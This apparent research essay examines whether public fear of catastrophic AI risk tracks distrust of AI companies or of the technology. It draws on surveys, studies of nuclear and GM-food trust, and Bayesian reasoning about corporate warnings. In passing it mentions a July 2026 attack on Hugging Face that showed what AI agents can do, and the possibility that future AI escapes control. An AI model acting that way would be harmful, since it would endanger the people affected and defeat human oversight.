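On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an accord on superintelligence with the heads of six technology companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the companies would "self-police". Each company agreed to internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor that it hires itself. No court can enforce the accord, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

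This arrangement makes sense if the companies are competent and intend to keep their promises. A careless company could choose a lenient auditor, ignore the findings or withdraw. It would be most likely to do so when a model was both dangerous and valuable, which is when an audit matters most.

Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits, so the check doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. The law still needs auditors who understand the most advanced models, and the national security practitioners broadly agreed that independent means of testing are lacking. If most qualified people work for the AI companies or hope to, an auditor can be formally independent and still see the risks much as the industry does.

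The two policies reflect different levels of trust in firms, but not necessarily different estimates of how likely a catastrophe is. An official who puts the risk at 0.1% could support compulsory audits to catch ordinary faults and false claims. Another who puts it at 20% could prefer the accord because companies might accept it at once, or because a strict law might help China.

### How much speeches and votes reveal

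Politicians' public positions are weak evidence of what they privately believe. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prevent the development of superintelligence. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, ControlAI drafted the bill, and bills of this kind very rarely become law. Sobel may be deeply worried, but a politician who only wanted to start a debate could easily have introduced the same text.

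Votes can also conceal disagreement about what the problem is. In 2019, Idaho's legislature considered a bill on software that predicts whether defendants are safe to release before trial. As Jacobson and colleagues recount, its supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, which some members disputed. The sponsor dropped a requirement to show that the software was free from bias, but kept one for companies to open their methods to public inspection, with no exceptions for trade secrets. The legislature then passed the bill unanimously, though members had agreed only that companies shouldn't keep their methods secret.

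Trump's actions are as hard to interpret as his speeches. In the same month that he ruled out brakes on AI, he agreed with Xi Jinping to set up an AI safety channel, CBS News reported. He may take the danger more seriously than he admits, or he may have wanted a diplomatic success.

Confidential surveys reduce the pressure on officials to please voters, donors and party leaders, but the officials who choose to answer are probably more interested in AI than their colleagues, and may be more worried about it.

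## Which prior attitude matters more, views of the firms or of technology

A poll can find that most people fear AI and that most distrust AI companies without showing that the two attitudes are connected. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 73% of Americans were concerned about human survival and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The share who held both views could be anywhere from 47% to 73%, and would be 54% if the attitudes were unrelated.

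If 47% of respondents were both distrustful and concerned, about 64% of the distrustful would be concerned, compared with 100% of everyone else, so distrust would go with less concern. If the overlap were 73%, 99% of the distrustful would be concerned and no one else would be. At 54%, both groups would be equally concerned. Finding out which of these is closest to the truth requires each respondent's answers to both questions.

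Comparisons between countries have the same weakness. Morning Consult's *Gauging Global Consumers' Fear About Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares 19 countries and finds that people in countries with less trust in the technology industry tend to see AI as more of a threat to their country. The United States had the second-highest level of fear and China the second-lowest. But the polling firm suggests that people in rich countries feel more threatened because more of them do office work that AI could automate. Trust in the industry might be lower in those countries for unrelated reasons, such as disputes over privacy and monopolies. The comparison is a reason to look for a link between trust in the industry and fear of AI among individuals, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

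To find out which attitude matters more, researchers need to ask each person what they think of the firms, what they think of technology, and how likely they think a catastrophe is. Most surveys omit at least one of these questions, usually the last.

### What techno-skepticism predicts

In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022) measured techno-skepticism and three other broad values. In April and May 2021 they surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 students who were finishing a graduate course in AI. Nearly all the students had worked in computing or another technical field.

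Like techno-skepticism, the other three values are general outlooks, not opinions about AI. Individualists think people should secure their own well-being without help or interference from society. Egalitarians want more equality between groups that differ in race, gender, wealth or political power. Risk-averse people avoid small risks even when that means giving up larger benefits. The researchers used four survey questions to measure each value.

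They related these values to opinions about AI using a structural equation model, a set of linked equations specified before the analysis. The model treats each value as a hidden trait that a person's four answers measure imperfectly. In the model, the values, along with age, income, politics and other characteristics, can influence how much a person expects AI to benefit them and society. All of these can influence whether the person wants AI to be used, carefully managed or regulated by the government. A computer finds the link strengths that best reproduce the correlations in people's answers.

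The researchers then removed the links from the four values to opinions about AI and fitted the model again. The share of variation it explained fell from 26% to 11% for expected benefit to society, from 24% to 9% for support for careful management, and from 20% to 8% for support for government regulation. It hardly changed for support for using AI, falling from 47% to 46%, because people's expectations of benefit already predict that support well.

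Techno-skepticism accounts for only part of these differences, since the researchers removed all four values at once. Techno-skeptics tended to be less supportive of using AI, but risk-averse people, surprisingly, tended to be more supportive. This suggests that disliking danger in general is separate from disliking technology.

The techno-skepticism scale also includes distrust of developers. Three of its four statements express worry about where technology is leading, discomfort with it, and the belief that it has become "dangerous and unmanageable". The fourth, that new technologies are more about profit than about improving people's lives, is a complaint about the motives of those who sell them. Someone who likes new technology but distrusts the companies that make it might agree with only the fourth statement and get the same middling score as someone who is mildly uneasy about everything.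 Techno-skepticism, as measured here, may therefore predict opinions about AI partly because it captures distrust of firms.

The belief that technology is dangerous and unmanageable raises a different problem for using the scale to predict perceived catastrophic risk. A person who holds that belief has already given something close to a risk rating, so a strong link to fear of AI would partly reflect overlap between the questions. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues avoided this problem because they asked about expected benefit and support for policies rather than danger, and a person can expect little benefit from AI without fearing it.

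### Trust in companies compared with trust in AI systems

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to comparing the two attitudes. It analyses a survey of 1,099 American adults, conducted between May and July 2023, that measured trust in AI companies separately from trust in AI systems and included a question about extinction.

The survey's measure of trust in companies averages three answers. Respondents rated their trust in the companies involved in AI from 1 to 7. They also said whether they trusted the creators of large language models to put safety over profits, and the creators of an AI to control all its current and future versions. On these two questions, "no" counted as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7. Average trust in companies was 3.3, slightly below the middle of the scale. Trust in AI systems, which included chatbots,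 language models, robots and game-playing AI, averaged 3.9.

Perceived risk was the average of four ratings, also from 1 to 7. Respondents rated how strongly they agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that AI or robots may harm them personally, people in the United States, and future generations. Agreement was lowest for extinction, averaging 3.9, compared with 5.1 for harm to future generations. Only one of the four ratings concerns catastrophic risk, and the other three could reflect fears of unemployment or fraud.

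Perceived risk had a correlation of −0.39 with trust in companies and −0.43 with trust in AI systems, so people who distrusted either one tended to see more danger. Correlations run from −1 to 1 and show how closely two measures move together. The researchers used regressions only to predict support for restricting AI, and didn't run one to test whether trust in companies predicts perceived risk.

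Some distrustful people may have dismissed the companies' warnings as salesmanship, but this effect was too weak or too rare to reverse this pattern. A correlation of −0.39 means that trust in companies accounts for only about 15% of the variation in perceived risk, so many people could distrust the companies without being worried.

The two correlations are too close to show by themselves which attitude matters more, particularly because people who trusted the companies also tended to trust the systems, with a correlation of 0.67. A rough calculation from these three numbers can estimate how each attitude relates to perceived risk when the other is held constant. If two people trusted AI systems equally but one trusted the companies more by one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average), that person's rating of the risk would be about 0.19 standard deviations lower. The gap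 would be about 0.31 if they trusted the companies equally and differed by the same amount in their trust in AI systems.

That seems to put attitudes to the technology ahead. But trust in companies is the noisier measure, because it has fewer questions and two of them offered only three possible answers, and noise makes any link look weaker than it is. After a standard correction based on the consistency of people's answers, the gaps are nearly equal, at about 0.25 for companies and 0.28 for AI systems. The calculation does not adjust for age, gender or anything else that might affect these attitudes.

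The question about control makes the link between distrust of companies and fear of catastrophe harder to interpret. Someone who doubts that an AI's creators can control all its future versions may have no complaint about the companies. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer "no" however good the developers' intentions were. That answer counts as distrust of companies, but it is also a reason to expect a catastrophe, so including the question probably makes the link look stronger than it is.

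Distrust of AI companies may also be part of a wider distrust of institutions. Trust in companies correlated at 0.68 with a single question about trust in governments, about as strongly as with trust in AI systems. People who trusted governments less also tended to see more risk from AI. Some of the apparent influence of views about firms could therefore come from a general distrust of those in power.

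### From perceived risk to policy

Bullock and colleagues predicted support for slowing AI development through public campaigns or regulation, and support for banning smarter-than-human AI, the data centres that could train it, and sentient machines. They first included the three kinds of trust and demographic details as predictors, then added perceived risk. The table gives the change in support, in standard deviations, that goes with a one-standard-deviation increase in each attitude.

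| Attitude | Slowing AI, trust only | Slowing AI, with perceived risk | Banning advanced AI, trust only | Banning advanced AI, with perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Trust in government to regulate AI | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Perceived risk | | 0.49 | | 0.59 |

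Trust in AI systems is a stronger predictor than trust in companies throughout. The difference is especially clear for bans, where trust in companies has only a small link to support, which disappears after controlling for perceived risk. Among people who perceive the same risk, those who trust the companies are still somewhat less likely to want a slowdown, perhaps because they think the companies can set a sensible pace themselves.

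Bullock and colleagues suggest that trust in companies may matter mainly because it affects how risky people think AI is. Their results are consistent with that explanation, but they are equally consistent with people who already fear AI coming to distrust the companies building it.

Yang, Krause and colleagues found a related pattern in another national survey of US adults. Those with greater trust in the people and organisations managing AI tended to support the technology more, and views of its risks and benefits accounted for part of that link. The strength or direction of the link differed significantly between liberals and conservatives, so a national average could hide differences between groups. The researchers measured support for AI as the outcome and treated perceived risk as an intermediate step between trust and support.

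### Everyday worries about AI

*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey that asked 1,330 American adults about both technology and the people who develop it. One question asked whether science can overcome almost any problem or creates new problems in place of old ones. The researchers call this trust in science, but it is close to the opposite of techno-skepticism. Another asked whether Silicon Valley's innovators should be free to innovate while planning for any side effects of AI.

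The outcome was general concern, measured by how worried respondents said they were about eight possible developments, including faked election images, telephone scams, over-policing and robots that care for the elderly. None of the items mentioned extinction, and the closest to catastrophic risk was the possibility that robots might become conscious.

Faith in science and support for Silicon Valley's freedom were equally linked to lower concern. Each additional point on either seven-point scale was associated with 0.17 points less concern, also on a seven-point scale. A person at the top of one scale would be about one point less worried than a similar person at the bottom. The two attitudes were also nearly tied in the 2023 survey, although the questions and harms were different, so neither survey shows that one attitude is clearly the better predictor of worry.

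The gap was wider for support for developing AI further, which was 0.38 points higher for each point of support for Silicon Valley's freedom and 0.22 points higher for each point of faith in science. This may not show that views of the industry matter more for policy, which would be the reverse of what Bullock and colleagues found, because wanting innovators to be free is itself a view about policy and is bound to go with support for development. It is also a poor measure of trust, since a libertarian could think Silicon Valley's leaders are greedy and still not want the government to restrain them.

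A preference for caution predicted worry at least as well as views of the firms or of technology did. Concern was 0.22 points higher for each additional point of agreement that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before they release more AI. Political party made no significant difference once Palm and colleagues controlled for the other attitudes. People who had used tools such as ChatGPT more often were less concerned, but they may have used them more because they were less concerned to begin with.

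### How separate the two attitudes are

Asking which attitude matters more has little point if people don't distinguish between AI and the companies that build it. *User trust in AI and major tech companies in twelve countries* (Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues, 2026) provides the widest evidence on whether they do. It surveyed 11,259 people in Africa, Asia, Australia, Europe and the Americas in autumn 2024, all of whom already used AI tools or other smart technology. The outcomes were trust in AI in general, in companies developing AI, and in social media giants, each measured from 1 to 7. The survey didn't measure perceived risk or support for regulation.

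Average trust in AI and in the companies developing it was nearly identical in all 12 countries, with the largest gap, 0.19 points, in Australia. In the United States, the averages were 3.42 for AI and 3.44 for the companies. Trust in social media giants was 0.3 to 0.6 points lower than trust in AI companies in every country. People therefore seem to judge AI companies more as they judge AI than as they judge social media giants, although Google appeared as an example in both groups.

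The researchers also tested whether people who thought well of AI were more likely to trust the companies, since similar averages don't prove that the same people gave similar answers. They measured positive attitudes by how much people agreed, for example, that AI has many beneficial applications. In the United States, an increase of one standard deviation in positive attitudes went with an increase of 0.28 in trust in AI companies, but only 0.18 in trust in social media giants. For AI companies, the increase ranged from 0.35 in Japan to 0.06 in Ireland, where it wasn't statistically significant.

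These links are too weak to treat the two attitudes as one. Knowing an Irish user's opinion of AI barely helps predict whether they trust the companies developing it. The sample leaves out people who avoid such technology, many of whom are probably strong techno-skeptics. Cvetkovic and colleagues might have found a closer link if they had included them.

People who felt that technology brought them closer to others tended to trust AI companies more, and this feeling predicted trust more consistently than liking AI did. It was a significant predictor in every country, and in most of them it was at least as strong a predictor as liking AI. Some people may therefore trust a company because its products fit well into their social lives, without having considered whether the company is careful.

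Tam, Kim and Gong (2025), in *Support for Businesses’ Use of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish distrust, an active expectation that a business will do harm, from a lack of trust. In a survey of 420 Australian consumers, they found that trust and distrust, along with faith in technology and expected benefits, helped shape attitudes to businesses that use AI. Those businesses might be banks or shops with a chatbot, so the findings don't carry over directly to the companies that build the most capable systems. But the distinction matters for polls like Quinnipiac's, because a person who has no trust in AI leaders may suspect them of recklessness or may simply know nothing about them, and only suspicion is an obvious reason to expect a disaster.

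### Trusting technology while seeing its dangers

*Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026) challenges the idea, which the American surveys might suggest, that trust and perceived risk are opposites. It draws on face-to-face interviews with 10,294 Chinese adults between October 2024 and February 2025. It concerns trust in automated technology, not in firms. Its measure of risk covers job losses, privacy, bias and other ethical problems, so the outcomes are general concern and willingness to accept AI, not catastrophic risk.

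The researchers distinguished four parts of trust: a general readiness to rely on automated systems (trusting stance), and beliefs that such systems are competent, act in people's interests (benevolence), and keep to accepted principles (integrity). All four were associated with greater expected benefits, but only benevolence was associated with lower perceived risk (coefficient −0.20). A trusting stance was associated with slightly higher perceived risk (0.07), while competence and integrity had no significant association with it.

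The researchers call this combination "vigilant trust". They argue that people who are open to a technology pay more attention to information about it, and so notice both its promise and its dangers. Consistent with this, people who knew more about AI saw more benefits and more risks. People who saw more risk even tended to be slightly more accepting of AI.

A less interesting explanation is that some respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they hear, which would give them high scores on both trust and risk. One sign of this is that responses to a statement expressing wariness of automated systems were almost unrelated to responses to a statement that such systems are competent, when the two should have been opposed. The researchers therefore dropped the wariness statement from their measure. They also excluded from the main analysis people who answered "don't know" to key questions,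 more than a third of those interviewed. The remaining respondents were probably more familiar with AI, and their attitudes may be unusual.

Despite these problems, *Beyond Risk Reduction* suggests that a general liking for technology and a belief in its good intentions relate differently to perceived risk. The belief in good intentions is closer to trust in firms, since a person who expects a machine to work against them may be thinking of whoever built it. But the questions were about automated systems and named no company, so it is unclear how many respondents had the builders in mind.

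## Whether trust in firms causes the risk judgement or follows from it

In the 2023 survey that Bullock and colleagues analysed, Americans who trusted AI companies less tended to see more danger in AI. Researchers have argued for decades about a similar link in attitudes to nuclear power and genetically modified food, and have proposed three explanations for it.

Distrust of firms may raise perceived risk. Hardly anyone can inspect a reactor or an AI model, so people judge whether those in charge seem careful and honest, and a bad impression makes the hazard look bigger. Perceived risk may instead cause distrust, if people who already dislike a technology because they think it is dangerous come to distrust whoever makes it. A third possibility is that a general like or dislike of the technology shapes both trust and perceived risk, and neither affects the other.

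If people judge the risk of AI by how much they trust the company building it, a company that becomes more careful, and is seen to do so, will lower the risk they perceive. If they instead judge the company by its technology, better conduct may do little to change either their trust or the risk they perceive.

### A correlation with no causal effect behind it

Suppose that warmth toward AI in general has a correlation of 0.6 with trust in AI companies and −0.7 with perceived risk, and that nothing else links trust to risk. People who feel warmer toward AI will tend to trust the companies more and see less risk, so trust and perceived risk will correlate at 0.6 × −0.7 = −0.42. That is slightly stronger than the −0.39 in the 2023 survey, although neither attitude affects the other in this invented example.

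To look for a common cause, researchers can hold feeling constant, which amounts to comparing people who feel equally warm toward AI. The usual formula subtracts the part of the correlation that runs through feeling and rescales what is left:

(−0.42 − (0.6 × −0.7)) ÷ √((1 − 0.6²) × (1 − 0.7²)) = 0

Among people with the same feeling toward AI, those who trust the companies see just as much danger as those who don't.

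Real questionnaires measure feeling less accurately than this. If 30% of the variation in people's feeling scores were random noise, holding the scores constant would still leave a correlation of about −0.18 between trust and perceived risk, which a researcher could mistake for an effect of trust.

A result of exactly zero wouldn't settle the matter either. Suppose instead that people who come to see a company as careful start to like AI, and that liking it makes them see less danger. With the same correlations of 0.6 and −0.7, trust and risk would again correlate at −0.42, and the link would again vanish among people who feel the same about AI. But in this version distrust does raise perceived risk. Correlations from a single survey can't distinguish between the two versions.

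### Trust in those who manage a hazard

In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) argued that public conflicts over risk come from technological and social changes that systematically destroy trust, not from ignorance or irrationality. His best-known evidence is an experiment that Eiser and White (2006) describe in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*. Slovic and his colleagues showed people 45 statements about how well or badly a nuclear power plant was run. For example, one statement described good records of operations and fuel shipments, and its counterpart described poor ones. Bad news reduced trust more than good news increased it.

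Slovic called this trust asymmetry. *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) reports the same pattern among 396 people in Britain who were asked about genetically modified food. But *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys in which people's initial trust in the industry mattered as well as the kind of news.

These studies support only half of the reliance explanation. They show that news about a manager's record can change trust, but they did not test whether people who lose trust then judge the hazard to be greater.

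Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, asked 91 people to rate the risks and benefits of 25 hazardous technologies and activities, their trust in the authorities managing each one, and their own knowledge of it. Trust correlated strongly with perceived risk and benefit for hazards that people knew little about, but there was no significant correlation for hazards they knew well.

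The reliance explanation predicts this pattern, because people who know about a hazard have less need to rely on someone else's judgement. But common feeling could also produce it, if people who know little about a hazard answer every question about it from the same vague like or dislike. With only 91 people in the sample, a correlation has to be about 0.2 or stronger, in either direction, to be statistically significant, so a weak link for the familiar hazards could have gone undetected.

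People who saw more risk in a hazard also tended to see less benefit, and this connection weakened when Siegrist and Cvetkovich held trust constant. Trust may have shaped both judgements, or it may have served as a rough measure of how people felt about the hazard.

A much larger repeat of the study, *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge* (Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues, 2024), contradicted the original's main finding. In 2022, the researchers asked 1,070 people about 33 hazards, including the original 25. The participants were students in Germany and the Netherlands and paid online respondents in the United States. Those with more trust in the authorities saw less risk on average, but the correlation was only −0.22, so trust accounted for about 5% of the differences in perceived risk between people.

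How much people felt they knew made little difference to the link between trust and perceived risk, and the small difference was in the opposite direction from the one found in 2000. An increase of one standard deviation in trust went with a fall in perceived risk of 0.18 standard deviations among people who felt they knew a lot and 0.15 among those who felt they knew little.

Those two figures come from comparing each person's answers about different hazards. The same person sees more risk in the hazards whose regulators they trust less. A general habit of distrusting authorities and fearing everything can't explain this pattern, because it would raise all of a person's risk ratings together. A separate feeling about each hazard could still explain it.

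Pauer and colleagues suggest that people rely on trust when they lack control, rather than when they lack knowledge. The link between trust and perceived risk was slightly stronger among people who felt they had less control over a hazard than they wanted (−0.13) than among those who felt they had more (−0.10). The researchers hadn't specified this analysis in advance, and the difference is too small to be strong evidence by itself.

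### Genetically modified food and the reverse explanation

Research on food has mostly gone against the reliance explanation. Eiser, Miles and Frewer (2002), in *Trust, perceived risk and attitudes toward food technologies*, asked whether trust might follow from people's attitudes. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in Risk Regulation*, used three sets of data on British opinions of genetically modified food to compare two models. In one model, trust in regulation affects perceived risk and benefit, which affect whether people accept the food. In the other, people's trust in the food's regulators expresses their overall opinion of the food.

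The second model fitted the British data better. General good or bad feeling also accounted for much of the correlation among trust, risk, benefit and acceptance. This makes the common-feeling explanation plausible, but trust could have helped to create that feeling, as the invented example shows.

Frewer, Scholderer and Bredahl (2003), in *Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods*, had stronger evidence on the order of events, because they measured attitudes before they measured trust. Their experiment involved 1,405 consumers in Denmark, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom:

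1. Participants gave their opinion of genetic modification in food production.
2. They received information that was either specific to a product or more general. The researchers attributed it to an industry association, a consumer organisation or a government source.
3. They evaluated a genetically modified beer or yoghurt, rated its risks and benefits, and said how far they trusted the source.

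The material had little influence on anyone, whichever source the researchers named. If people relied on trust, it should have had more influence when it came from a source they trusted. People's existing attitudes predicted their trust in the source, and Frewer and colleagues concluded that trust wasn't driving perceived risk.

Scholderer (2004), in *Consumer Attitudes towards Genetically Modified Foods in Europe*, gives effect sizes for evidently the same experiment. Existing attitudes explained 7% of the differences in how expert people thought the source was and 10% in how trustworthy they thought it. The identity of the source explained 4% and 6%. When the four countries were analysed separately, however, attitudes explained only 3% to 8% of the differences in trustworthiness, and in Germany the source mattered slightly more than attitudes. Existing attitudes therefore had a modest effect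 on trust, but most of the variation in trust came from neither attitudes nor the source.

The experiment is also a stronger test of whether leaflets persuade people than of the reliance explanation. It changed which organisation was named as the source of the information, but gave people no reason to think better or worse of that organisation. Trusting a consumer organisation to describe yoghurt accurately also differs from trusting a manufacturer to make it safely. And because attitudes hardly changed, the results provide little evidence about what would change them. Scholderer remarks that no earlier study of genetically modified food had changed attitudes either.

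In *A critical account of the relationship between institutional trust, risk perception*, Boecker and Nocella object to the reliance explanation on logical grounds. They argue that trust can't be the starting point because it plays a part in a decision only if the person already sees some risk. For example, someone who thinks a language model could never be dangerous has no reason to wonder whether OpenAI is careful. Boecker and Nocella's surveys in Italy and Germany also supported the view that trust and risk judgements both express a broader attitude.

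The objection shows that some sense of danger has to come first, but how large people judge the danger to be can still depend on trust. A passenger who already knows that any aircraft can crash may still rate a flight as riskier after learning which airline runs it.

### The same people before and after Fukushima

In *How a Nuclear Power Plant Accident Influences Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, Visschers and Siegrist (2013) surveyed 790 people in Switzerland five months before the March 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, and again directly after it. Trust and acceptance both fell after the accident, and perceptions of nuclear power became more negative. People who had been more trusting before the accident tended to remain so. Trust was strongly linked to perceived risk in both surveys.

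Visschers and Siegrist describe this link as an effect of trust, but they assumed that direction in their model. A strong link would also appear if fear of nuclear power had caused the distrust.

Trust fell even though the accident happened on another continent and the Swiss power stations were running as before. Fear of the technology may have spread to the people in charge of it, as the reverse explanation predicts. Or the Swiss may have concluded that their own operators, like the Japanese ones, could be wrong about safety, and so rated the risk higher. Two surveys five months apart, with the accident in between, can't show whether trust or perceived risk changed first.

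Two other studies by researchers in Switzerland covered a longer period. *Acceptance of nuclear power* (Siegrist and Visschers, 2013) followed 463 people through three surveys, the last of them half a year after the accident. *Why have some people changed their attitudes toward nuclear power* (Siegrist, Sütterlin and Keller, 2014) compared answers from about 15 months before the accident and about 20 months after it, and looked at supporters who had turned against nuclear power or become undecided. These people are the most useful for finding causes, because researchers can't tell which attitude changes first in someone whose attitudes never change.

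### Designs that could separate the explanations

Two decades after his study with Cvetkovich, Siegrist (2021) reviewed the field in *Trust and Risk Perception* and still regarded the direction of the effect as an open question. He noted that most studies are surveys that provide little information about cause, and he called for experiments on whether trust influences attitudes or follows from them. He also concluded that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the group of people.

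The main AI surveys have the same limitation. Bullock and colleagues and Palm and colleagues both analysed answers that people gave on one occasion. Yang and colleagues treated perceived risk as a step between trust and support for AI, which assumes the direction of influence, as in the Swiss model.

Interviewing the same people repeatedly in a panel study would be an improvement. The reliance explanation predicts that, among people who gave the same risk rating in January, those who distrusted AI companies will have become more worried by June. The reverse explanation predicts that, among people with equal trust in January, those who were more worried will have become more distrustful.

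The confidence poll that Brookings describes comes close to half of this test, since pessimism about technology in 2018 predicted lower confidence in large technology firms in 2021. This fits the idea that people judge firms by their technology. But the poll concerned technology in general, and the researchers didn't report whether people who distrusted the firms in 2018 later became more pessimistic about technology.

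Panel surveys can still mislead. A news story between interviews might change people's general feeling about AI, shifting their trust in firms within days but their risk ratings only after months. Trust would then seem to cause the later change in perceived risk, although the story caused both changes.

Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to receive different information, so the groups start with similar feelings about AI. If researchers could change one thing at a time, each explanation would predict different results.

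| What the experiment changes | Reliance predicts a change in | Reverse predicts a change in | Common feeling predicts a change in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's safety record | Trust and perceived risk | Trust only | Trust only |
| Evidence about the technology's dangers | Perceived risk only | Perceived risk and trust | Perceived risk only |
| How likeable the technology seems | Neither | Neither | Trust and perceived risk |

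It is difficult to change people's trust in a company without also changing what they know about its technology. People who read that a company hid a failed safety test learn that the company is dishonest, but also that its model failed, and the failure alone could raise their risk rating. A better experiment would describe the same fault in the same model to everyone, but tell half of the participants that the company reported it at once and the other half that it kept quiet for months. Any difference in perceived risk would then come from the company's conduct.

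The conduct an experiment describes also affects its result. Eiser and White report that information about a policy affects trust more than information about a single event, because a policy covers many cases. An experiment might therefore find no effect if it described one missed test, but a large effect if it described a standing rule to skip tests.

Real scandals would provide a more realistic test than invented records. The most useful scandal would involve only one company and reveal nothing new about the technology, as when an AI company's executives are found to have falsified its accounts. Researchers would ask the same people before and after the scandal how dangerous they thought each company's models were. If perceived danger rose only for the models of the company involved, this would support the reliance explanation. An equal rise for all companies would suggest that the scandal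 had made people more negative about AI in general.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a poor test by this standard. It gave people a reason to think OpenAI was careless, but it also showed what AI agents can do, regardless of who builds them. Anthropic has acknowledged similar, less severe incidents, so it can't serve as an unaffected comparison.

### How far food and nuclear power resemble AI

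Many of the older studies asked about trust in the authorities that regulate a hazard, whereas AI companies make most of the safety decisions about their own models. Pauer and colleagues describe three earlier studies, on COVID-19, eating meat and climate change, in which trust in authorities, but not trust in industry, predicted risk ratings among people who felt they lacked control. If that holds for AI, people's opinions of regulators could matter more than their opinions of OpenAI or Anthropic.

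It is also unclear whether AI counts as a familiar hazard. Of the 33 items on Pauer and colleagues' list, social media is the closest to the technology firms. It ranked second for how much people felt they knew about its risks and benefits, and its regulators ranked third from last for trust, averaging 2.8 on a seven-point scale. Many chatbot users may also feel they know AI well. But nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe, and someone who can judge whether a chatbot's answers are reliable may still depend on others to judge whether its successors could escape control.

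Opinions of genetically modified food were unusually hard to change. In Scholderer's analysis, attempts at persuasion made people's answers slightly more erratic but did not change their underlying attitudes. Opinions about catastrophic AI risk are probably less settled, since many people have only recently begun to think about it. News about a company could therefore influence those opinions more than leaflets influenced European shoppers' opinions of genetically modified food.

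The largest difference is that AI makers publicise the danger themselves. There is a partial precedent in genetics. Scholderer recalls that in 1974 Paul Berg and several colleagues called for a moratorium on their own field's new technique until someone had evaluated the hazards, and that the scientists lifted it a year later. But they were researchers, and they spoke before there was any modified food to sell, whereas AI companies warn about products they are already selling.

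The food experiment used material designed to persuade people of the benefits of genetic modification, so believing the source meant worrying less. By contrast, people who believe an AI company's warnings worry more, although those who also think the company is careful may expect it to prevent a disaster.

None of the 2023 survey's trust questions specifically measured whether people believe those warnings, so the negative correlation may be weak evidence about people who do. An experiment on AI would need to change a company's reputation for care separately from its reputation for honesty.

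## What a warning is worth when the firm profits from AI

A company's warning about its own technology is informative only if the company would be less likely to give it when there was no danger. Profit matters because it can give a company a reason to warn whether or not the danger is real. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can be used to calculate how much a warning should change the estimated risk.

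### How far a warning should move a reader

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that a company's next AI system is dangerous, meaning it would cause a catastrophe if the company mishandled it. The reader also thinks there is an 80% chance that the company will warn the public if the system is dangerous, and a 20% chance that it will do so by mistake or for attention if the system isn't.

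Out of 1,000 such systems, 50 would be dangerous, and the company would warn about 40 of them. It would also warn about 190 of the 950 harmless ones. Of the 230 warnings, 40 would be about a dangerous system, or about 17%. As a formula:

(0.8 × 0.05) ÷ (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.04 ÷ 0.23 ≈ 17%

A more cynical reader also starts with a 5% estimate that the system is dangerous, but thinks the company would warn with probability 0.8 whether or not it is. Out of 1,000 such systems, the company would warn about 40 dangerous ones and 760 harmless ones. Since 40 out of 800 is 5%, the warning doesn't change this reader's estimate.

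The cynical reader still has no reason to go below 5%. Someone who reasons that AI must be safe because companies only talk about extinction to sell their products has treated a worthless warning as evidence of safety. But cynicism can justify reversing an earlier increase. Someone who went from 5% to 17% because of a company's warning, and then learned that the company would have given it whether or not the risk was real, should return to 5%.

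A warning should lower a reader's estimate of the danger only if the company is more likely to warn when there is no danger. A firm with a dangerous product might hide the danger from regulators, while a firm with a disappointing one might claim it is dangerously powerful. If the probability of a warning were 0.2 when the danger was real and 0.8 when it was not, a warning would reduce a reader's estimate from 5% to 1.3%. But this theory of how companies behave needs evidence beyond their profit motive.

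The same test applies to reassurance. A company that profits from public calm might call its system safe whether or not it is, so anyone who ignores Dario Amodei's alarm because his company profits from AI would, to be consistent, have to ignore Jensen Huang's optimism too.

Further warnings add less evidence than they seem to. A second warning about the same system, from an equally reliable company with independent judgement, would raise the trusting reader's estimate from 17% to 46%. But AI companies hire from the same small field and compete for the same investors, so their judgements aren't independent in that way. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* notes that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, all signed the 2023 statement that called extinction from AI a global priority. Their three signatures are weaker evidence than three independent assessments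 would be.

### Nearly equal ratings by opposite paths

In this example, a catastrophe also requires the company to mishandle the system. Suppose the trusting reader puts the chance of that at 0.2 and the distrustful reader puts it at 0.8. The trusting reader's total is 17% × 0.2, or 3.4%, and the distrustful reader's is 5% × 0.8, or 4%. If a survey recorded only the totals, trust would seem to hardly matter, although it changed both steps of the calculation.

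Trust in a company's honesty and trust in its care don't have to go together. Separating them gives four possible totals:

| | Expects careful handling (0.2) | Expects careless handling (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the warning (17%) | 3.5% | 14% |
| Thinks the company would have warned anyway (5%) | 1% | 4% |

The most worried reader believes the company's warning but doesn't expect the company to handle the danger well. Jacob Coxon took roughly this view when he left Anthropic. He thought his colleagues' fear was real and expected competition to make the company cut corners. The least worried reader treats the warning like most advertising, as an exaggerated claim about a product that is probably safe.

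The trusting and distrustful readers give similar totals but would react differently to new evidence. If an independent test convinced both that the chance of a dangerous system was 50%, the trusting reader's total would rise to 10% and the distrustful reader's to 40%.

### What makes an act a costly signal

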